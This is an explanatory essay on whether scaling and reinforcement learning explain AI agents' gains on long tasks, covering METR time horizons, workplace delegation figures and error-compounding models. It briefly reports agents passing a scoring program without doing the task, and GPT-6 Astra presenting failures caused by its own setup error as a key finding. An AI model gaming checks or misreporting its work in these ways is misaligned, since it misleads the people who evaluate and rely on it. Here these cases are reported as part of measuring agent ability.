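# Do scaling and reinforcement learning explain why AI agents became reliable on long tasks?

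## The dispute and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and sees the result before choosing the next one. In 2024, agents could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes. By late 2026, they often finish tasks that take a skilled person days. Researchers disagree about why. Some credit larger models and more training by trial and reward, applied to the same kind of model as before. Others hold that reliable long-term work needs something these models still lack, either learning that continues after training or an explicit model of the world.

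### One repair, step by step

A typical delegated task, from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, is to fix a bug in a program's "auth module", the part that checks who is logging in. The person types one sentence to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and can then do something else.

Before the language model receives that sentence, the software around it adds a list of the tools the model may use (one runs commands, another keeps a plan), the rules on which folders it may change, and the name of the folder it is working in. Together with the sentence, these form one long text called the prompt. The model first replies with a request to print the contents of a file. The software runs the command, appends the contents to the prompt and sends the whole text back. The model then requests a run of the existing tests, and some of them fail. The software adds the failure messages to the prompt, the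 model requests an edit, the software makes it, and the tests run again. A linter, a program that checks code for style and simple mistakes, reports an error, so the agent makes another edit and runs the tests again. The agent then commits the change, which means that it records the new version in the project's history, and the model ends the loop by writing a message to the person. In general, the loop repeats as long as the model's reply contains a request for a tool (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

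Each action in this chain is a step, and the repair takes perhaps ten. The model retains nothing between steps, so with every call Codex sends the full history, including whatever the agent has found out about the fault. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in and produce in one call, so the history cannot grow forever. Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls for a single request. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, a process engineers call compaction.

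Mistakes stay in the history as well. If the agent misreads the cause of the fault at its third step, its later edits build on the misreading until something exposes it. Here the failing tests give it a chance of recovery, which means noticing and repairing a mistake before it ruins the task. Not every task has such a check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) follows a run of 98 actions in 22 minutes. Two of them mattered more than the other 96 together because only they changed anything in the outside world: the agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person.

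According to the same paper, repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty, so a long run may be a sign of trouble rather than skill. This problem affects much of the evidence in this dispute, and it is why the research organization METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert takes to complete it. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model can complete with a stated probability of success.

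### The model and what surrounds it

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Repeating this process produces sentences, commands and code.

Developers set the weights in two main phases. In pretraining, the first, more general phase, the network predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. For the login fault, the reward might be one point if all the tests pass after the repair and zero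 otherwise. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that pretraining gives the network something to learn from at every token, while an RL task can run to thousands or even millions of tokens before producing a result.

Current models usually write text to reason with, called thinking tokens, before they answer or act. According to Ord, the shift to using RL to train this reasoning came in 2024. Longer thinking and heavier RL therefore arrived at about the same time, and separating their effects takes some care.

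The harness is the software around the model. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, the model writes plans and requests but executes nothing, while the harness assembles the prompt, runs the tools, enforces permissions and carries information from one session to the next.

A network's architecture is what its layers compute and how information passes between them. It is distinct from the network's size, training and harness. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a 2017 design in which each token draws on the tokens before it through a mechanism called attention. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that "transformer + RL" is basically the current recipe.

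### The two explanations and who holds them

The scaling explanation attributes reliability on long tasks to a lower step error rate, which is the probability that a given step goes wrong. A long task has many steps, and any of them can go wrong. Larger models and more reinforcement learning (RL) lower the rate. Once it is low enough, agents begin to complete long chains of steps, and handing over a task takes a person less time than doing it, even counting the time spent checking. On this account, agents in 2026 differ from those in 2024 only in making far fewer errors, and more scaling and RL will let agents complete even longer tasks.

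Direct evidence supports part of this explanation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that reliability per step rises with the number of weights across a range of open models. Reliability had a modest positive correlation of 0.36 with the logarithm of size, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation. The study also found diminishing returns, and no model was perfect on any non-trivial task, so each model will fall below the reliability a user demands if the task is long enough. This is compatible with the scaling explanation, which requires that length to keep increasing but doesn't require errors to disappear.

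*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that long runs fail mainly because the agent cannot see its first error, and less because errors are frequent. This is harder for the scaling explanation to account for. If RL teaches models to catch their own mistakes, the explanation still fits well enough, though "lower step error" is too narrow a name for what training achieved. If catching mistakes takes a separate checking program, some of the credit belongs to the harness.

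The rival explanation has two versions. Supporters of continual learning hold that an agent needs lasting improvement from experience after deployment. In the strict sense of the term, this improvement comes from changes to the agent's weights. Supporters of world models hold that an agent needs a model that predicts which state will follow from a given state and action. Both groups can accept that step error fell.

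Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, is the most prominent holder of the scaling view. He told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that pretraining and RL, together with what models learn within a long context, "may just be enough". Patel takes the continual-learning side. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he grants that progress has been fast but says that models still cannot learn on the job. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they also say they want each agent to learn its own model of the world, so they partly share both the continual-learning and world-model views. Yann LeCun, the main advocate of world models, left Meta to build them at his company AMI (Dina 2026, *A toddler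 beats ChatGPT*).

Demis Hassabis is harder to assign to one side. He has been chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet since August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). He told the newsletter Big Technology that known techniques still have plenty of room to improve, but that "one or two more big breakthroughs" may be necessary, and he named continual learning as one candidate. He has also named world models, according to a forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*.

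Hassabis, Amodei and LeCun are talking about different targets. Hassabis means artificial general intelligence, Amodei means what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and LeCun means real intelligence of the kind a child or an animal has. An agent that looks after a company's login system for six months would be a considerable achievement but would still fall short of all three. So LeCun could be right about intelligence even if transformers can do the six-month job.

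### What caused the rise, and whether it is enough

People in this dispute often conflate two questions. The first is what made agents so much more reliable between 2024 and late 2026. The second is whether the same causes, if they continue, will produce agents that can do work lasting months.

Most of the testimony about the recent past bears only on the historical question, and some of it is imprecise. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison 2026). He credits the models' quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity. This is useful evidence about timing from an expert user, but a user's impression cannot show which part of a model's training produced the change. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), the industry analysts AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel are more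 specific, attributing the major gains of the preceding months to rising RL compute. They add that pretraining was still improving at the time, so more than one thing was changing at once.

Even if they are right, the forecast remains open, as the login system shows. Suppose that in 2024 an agent made a serious mistake about once in ten steps and rarely finished a repair. Its developers then trained the model with RL on many thousands of software faults, and it now makes a serious mistake once in several hundred steps and finishes nearly every repair. The company puts the agent in charge of the system for half a year. In the first week, an engineer explains that one group of customers logs in through an old server that nobody may restart. Unless that is written to a file, the agent won't know it in the next session. Even with the file, the agent starts its fiftieth repair with the same weights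 as its first, and it keeps only what it or somebody else wrote down from the previous forty-nine. RL caused the agent's improvement, but the agent still lacks continual learning in the strict sense.

The example doesn't show whether continual learning is necessary, since good notes might be enough. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic is still working on continual learning and has a good chance of solving it within a year or two, but also that models can get most of the way without it. He and his critics therefore largely agree on what is missing but disagree about how much it matters. Patel also asked Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, what technical obstacle could still prevent superintelligence by 2036. Millidge named a failure to generalize together with unsolved continual learning, but he thought this combination unlikely because RL already generalizes in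 practice.

The tasks in existing tests are too short to settle the forecast. *EdgeBench* (2026), which is long by the standards of the field, has 134 tasks on which agents run for at least twelve hours. The tasks represent an average of 57.2 hours of expert effort, or about a week and a half of full-time work. Six months of full-time work is roughly 1,000 hours, about eighteen times as long.

### What would count as a new architecture

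The claim that agents improved "with no new kind of model" depends on what counts as a new kind of model. A workable definition is a new architecture, meaning a network that computes in a different way or an added network with a different job. The same network made larger, trained for longer or surrounded by better software does not count. This definition sorts the changes raised most often in the dispute as follows.

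| Change | Where it lies | New architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| More RL on more kinds of task | Training | No |
| Notes and summaries that carry over between sessions | Harness | No |
| Weights that keep changing after deployment | Training, extended into use | Only if it requires a redesigned network |
| A different attention mechanism, for longer contexts | Network | Yes, though a modest one |
| A world model implicit in a language model's weights | A product of training | No |
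| A world model as a separate network | Network | Yes |

Continual learning, in the third row, could come from a new way of training the transformer, without any change to the transformer itself. That would be consistent with the claim that no new architecture is needed, but it would count against the scaling explanation, which holds that more of the existing training is enough. A claim that agents need "something new" should therefore specify whether it means a new architecture or a new way of learning.

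The border between harness and learning is also less firm than the table suggests. According to The Decoder, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can begin a long project by writing a progress file that later sessions read and update, so continuity lies in the files rather than the model. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats such notes as functionally the same as compaction and predicts that they will become quite useful as a substitute for continual learning. To the engineer who mentioned the old server, an agent that reads its notes and leaves the server alone has learned something, though by the strict definition it has not, because its weights have not changed. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "long-term memory" for all of these cases, whether the information sits in the context, in an outside store or in the weights. That is reasonable for a survey, but it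 hides whether the weights changed, which is the difference the continual-learning camp cares about.

It is also hard to divide the credit between model and harness. The engineer Addy Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, separates reasoning over many dependent steps, which he considers mostly a matter of model quality, from keeping a process running for hours or days. The distinction is sound, but a successful run depends on both. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and they list measuring how much each contributes as one of the field's open problems. Training makes the two even harder to separate, because developers now train models to plan and use tools, skills that are useful only inside a harness. The network alone may look like the same transformer in 2024 and 2026, but someone who looks at the whole system sees a model with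 new training, working from files it wrote for itself, and could fairly call that a different kind of machine.

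## How much longer the tasks are that agents complete

The best-known figures for the size and timing of the rise in task length come from METR. Its time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From timed engineers to a horizon

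*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. The version METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and asks them to finish the tasks as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one engineer an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), 29% of the tasks have no valid human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

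A task also has to be a single piece of work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where every fix reveals another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

METR then places the model in a harness, adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Human reviewers check suspicious runs, since an agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR records whether each run succeeded or failed, along with how long the task takes a human.

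The last stage is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to that list. If *t* is the human time and *p* the probability that the agent succeeds, the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even. Both sides are then zero, so *t* = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon, the odds are four to one.

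When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points determine the whole curve and give a β of about 0.57, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. GPT-5 would have had about a 36% chance of completing a task of four and a half hours. The distance between the two horizons can also be used to test whether an agent's error rate stays constant through a task.

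### From five minutes to twelve hours

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave new estimates for 14 models on the enlarged set of tasks. The table below shows some of these estimates, along with a later figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
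| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

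METR raised its estimate of the length of tasks GPT-5 can complete from 138 minutes in August to 214 in January, after adding and revising its test tasks. The model itself had not changed. In March 2026, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January figures are not final. These revisions don't alter the broad trend, since the central estimate rose more than a hundredfold in the 21 months from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6.

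The estimates at the top of the table are much less certain than those in the middle. The enlarged set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. That leaves too few failures to estimate precisely the task length at which success falls to half, so the interval runs from most of a working day to more than a week and a half of full-time work. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks.

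In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the leading time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March she expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. She also doubted that a time horizon would still be a meaningful concept at that length. A month-long software project can usually be divided among several people, while debugging one failing test can't usefully be, so the project may be better seen as a set of shorter tasks. If so, an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might need only good record-keeping to make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because teams benefit from members who understand the whole project in ways the written records don't capture.

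METR responded with a harder set of tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows roughly tenfold in a year.

### Sudden or steady

In METR's data, the length of tasks that agents complete seems to have grown exponentially, at a rate that later increased. Andrej Karpathy's remark that coding agents began to work in December 2025 suggests a more sudden change.

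| Period | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, enlarged 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth is faster when measured from a later starting date, but the size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR did not rerun the oldest models on the new tasks, so both figures in the first row use the same early measurements. In the second row, much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. On the new set, the estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

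In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that a great expansion of RL could raise the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but it reached only a little over two. He estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He also noted that progress came without very large jumps, even though developers had scaled up RL heavily. If RL caused the acceleration, it did so gradually, over many months.

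Karpathy's impression is compatible with METR's curve because smooth growth in the horizon can still feel sudden to a user. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, a four-hour job succeeds about 24% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a one-hour horizon, and about 71% of the time with Opus 4.6, which has a twelve-hour horizon. Someone who regularly hands over four-hour jobs would therefore have seen the agent go from usually failing to usually succeeding within a year. The change was fastest as the horizon passed four hours, which happened between August and November 2025 on METR's estimates.

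Progress may have accelerated further since then. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with more than twice the horizon, but their intervals overlap so much that the comparison is weak evidence. METR's study of progress at Anthropic is stronger evidence. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities had advanced roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. This would explain why improvements arrive faster, but not which improvements made agents reliable.

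### How much the human times can bear

Every horizon depends on a conversion of human time into difficulty for an AI. METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data for 26 AI models. They estimated the shape of the conversion from the data and accounted for similarities between tasks in the same family. Their curves predicted success on held-out tasks better than the standard method on all twelve of their measures.

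The conversion was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is apparently not much harder than one that takes 3. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

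This matters most for 2024 and early 2025. The horizon rose from 5 minutes to an hour between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of that rise was in the flat stretch, so it probably exaggerates how much the models improved. The flat stretch doesn't explain the later growth, which was entirely above 30 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose twelvefold in a year, doubling about every 100 days. The doubling time would be about 150 days if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were at the low end of its interval, and about 60 days if it were at the high end.

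Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to human time, the rescaled points almost matched METR's chart. But they warn that the conversion may not stay straight for tasks longer than the present maximum of about 30 hours, and that another flat or steep stretch would distort the trend again.

Another weakness is that METR treats each human time as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in those times in the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, and the intervals around the horizons became 14% wider. The horizons changed more when failed human attempts were taken into account, rising by 28 to 47%, because tasks that some people fail are harder than they appear from the successful times alone.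 A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, a possible bias that remains untested. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the true growth has been faster than the chart shows. Current evidence supports the growth rate fairly well, at least on tasks of this kind, but a statement such as "this model has a twelve-hour horizon" could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

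### Work that employees hand over

Most office tasks are messier than METR's. The best workplace figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which covers how its own researchers use coding agents. The agents succeeded on 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, a figure also reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They succeeded on 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours.

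Success varied much more with the type of task than with its length. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs trained models. Doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by about 11 percentage points, while switching from one type of task to another lowered it by 54. The time a task takes a human is a useful measure of difficulty within METR's set, but in a workplace it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues, who also found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

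Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced in a post with the same main title that it now had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that agents were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding more often. This is compatible with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, because an agent can complete some well-defined tasks that would take a person days and still fail at many that would take an afternoon.

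The research group Epoch AI ran a stricter test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The researchers gave models work that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output against the rubric for a human employee. A task passes only if the output meets every item on the rubric. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. The researchers count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of that work.

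In one failed pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was studying so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Even if every later step was competent, this mistake made the conclusion worthless. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's house style, while a human designer given the same task drew a simple one.

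The average also understates how useful the models are, because the test drops tasks that AI has mastered. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Still, newer models also fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability, and none met the employee standard.

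### Tasks without a quick check

Epoch's models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. METR looked at this difference directly in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In the first, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the second, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had also included a conceptual-argument task earlier in the year, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release (METR, 2026).

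The reported results of the design task are hard to reconcile. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the same kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being useful to METR. The models still improved over the year on work that no program can score. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

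We would expect this pattern if RL caused much of the rise, because a reward is much harder to compute for the choice of a research direction, whose value may take months to appear, than for code that passes or fails its tests. But other explanations also fit the pattern. A person learning a job would also struggle where feedback is slow, and supporters of continual learning could take the same results as evidence that an agent needs experience in the particular workplace.

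### Are the benchmark horizons wrong?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that workplace data refute the famous charts. He compares horizons at the 80% level, converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number, to METR's scale. For the same models, the converted horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the strongest models available on September 1, 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's workplace figure is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

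Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks a machine can mark, so they select well-defined problems and leave out the messier parts of ordinary work. METR would agree with most of this. It has long warned that an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot do eight hours of a professional's normal work. The people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced employee would finish sooner. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when a person judges the work as a whole instead of a program checking it. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a ratio of 33 or 41 is within the range it expects.

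The ratios depend on a long chain of estimates. The 26.7-hour horizon at 80% success was converted from another index rather than measured by METR, and it falls in a range where METR distrusts even its direct measurements. The workplace estimate is also uncertain. A logistic curve fitted to OpenAI's 46% and 35%, using the midpoint of each band of task lengths, crosses 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 15 minutes. The 80% figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes, but it is an extrapolation far below the shortest task in either band.

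Another difficulty, which Naam acknowledges, is that researchers sometimes delegate tasks that nobody could complete as described. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. The agent must then succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, that requirement alone shortens the measured 80% horizon more than fivefold. People also delegate harder work as agents improve, which would slow the growth of a workplace horizon even as agents got better at any fixed set of tasks.

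These replies support METR's measurements more than the forecasts others have built on them. Reading a 100-hour horizon as the ability to replace an employee for two and a half weeks is the mistake Naam describes. An explanation of the rise therefore has to account for a very large improvement on well-specified, checkable software tasks, and a real improvement on delegated work, where agents still failed more than half the time on jobs of a few hours.

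### Half of the tasks, or every task half of the time

An agent with a 50% success rate might succeed on half of its attempts at every task, more or less at random, or it might always succeed on half of the tasks and never on the rest. METR reports that GPT-5 was in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

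The mixture matters a great deal to someone deciding what to delegate. An agent that succeeds at random half the time has under a 2% chance of succeeding in all six runs of a task. An agent like GPT-5 has about a 34% chance, assuming even odds on the mixed third. Retrying helps GPT-5 less, because a third of the tasks are beyond it however often it tries. Six attempts would give it at least one success on only about 66% of tasks, compared with 98% for the random agent. A user who learns which tasks belong to the dependable third can get reliable work from an agent whose average is only 50%.

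Nguyen and Fithian found the same concentration across all 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. The expected share would be about 60% if each run were independent and succeeded with the probability given by the fitted curve. Much of what looks like chance in an average success rate is therefore a stable difference between tasks of the same length. This pattern would not appear if agents failed simply because each step carried the same small risk.

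Agents were still inconsistent on the longest tasks in early 2026. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least sometimes, but Cotra counts only four that it solved reliably. A company using it for the other ten would need to check the results and run the agent again when it failed.

METR has not published horizons at 99% success. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. METR expects the trend at such levels to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar. GPT-5, for example, raised the best 50% horizon from 110 minutes to 137 and the best 80% horizon from 20 minutes to 25, an increase of about a quarter in both cases. But 80% to 99% is a large step, from one failure in five tasks to one in a hundred, and the similarity between the two lower levels is only indirect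 evidence about the trend at 99%.

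## How a small fall in step error makes delegation worthwhile

In 2023 Yann LeCun argued that language models could never be reliable over long outputs because their errors compound. A model writes one token at a time. Let *e* be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the model can never get back, an answer of *n* tokens is correct only when every token is, so the probability of success is

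*P* = (1 − *e*)^*n*

When *e* is 1%, the chance of success falls to 37% at 100 tokens and to 0.004% at 1,000. In a thread reproduced on the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training can reduce *e*, but he thought the problem would remain as long as models produce text one token at a time. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he showed a Harvard audience the same formula with the comment "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)".

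The argument also applies to agents if *e* is the step error rate and *n* is the number of steps. An agent with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time.

The algebra is sound, so any objection must be to the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a model in which the agent is either on or off track and may recover at each step. Suppose the agent goes off track at 1% of steps and, once off, has a 10% chance of recovering at each step. It then has about a 91% chance of being on track at the end, however long the task. The formula without recovery gives 0.7% after 500 steps.

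So *e* has to mean only mistakes the agent never repairs. This also makes tokens a poor unit for agents. An agent that misreads a file, sees a test fail and reads the file again has written hundreds of wrong tokens but lost only a little time.

### The same formula, solved for length

The formula can also give the length of task an agent can manage. Write *p* for the step accuracy, 1 − *e*, and *s* for the success rate a user requires. The horizon length *H* is the number of steps at which success has fallen to *s*, so *p*^*H* = *s*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

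*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

When the error rate *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is very close to −*e*, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69/*e*. Halving a small error rate therefore doubles the horizon.

| Step error rate | 50% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 steps | less than 1 step | 0.6% |
| 1% | 69 steps | 1 step | 37% |
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 10 steps | 90% |
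| 0.01% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps | 99% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew the opposite lesson from the same assumptions, which they credit to LeCun. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. Each doubling of the horizon requires a smaller gain than the last, first from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to slow while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, and their experiments found that step accuracy changes during a task.

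LeCun's conclusion and theirs are compatible, because an agent with any fixed error rate will fail at a long enough task, while a low enough error rate makes success at any given task nearly certain. They disagree about how far training can lower *e*, which can't be derived from the formula.

The fall in error is small only when measured in percentage points. If the formula held exactly, and steps took people equally long in short and long tasks, the hundredfold rise in METR's 50% time horizon from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 would have required the rate of unrepaired errors to fall about a hundredfold too. A fall from 2% to 0.02%, for example, is less than two percentage points but removes 99 of every 100 unrepaired errors. The scaling explanation has to account for a reduction of that size, whether models made fewer mistakes or repaired more of them.

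### Ord's half-life

METR measures tasks in human working time, and nobody can say exactly how many steps an hour of debugging contains. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by applying the compounding argument to minutes. His model gives each agent a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of a fatal mistake in the next minute of human working time is the same at every point in the task, provided none has happened yet. Success then decays like a radioactive substance. If *h* is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

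*P* = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two days' work by repeating the process. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

The model also predicts how much shorter the horizon becomes when a user needs more than even odds.

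| Required success | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 10 minutes |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Ord calculated how far the horizons for higher success rates would lag behind the 50% horizon, using METR's estimate at the time that horizons doubled every seven months. The 80% horizon would reach any given length about one year after the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about two years after it, and the 99% horizon about four years after it. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026, the 99% horizon lags the 50% horizon by less than two years.

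Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. But the measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than he predicted. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's constant hazard rate makes them about three times shorter. For GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes at release, his curve predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes.

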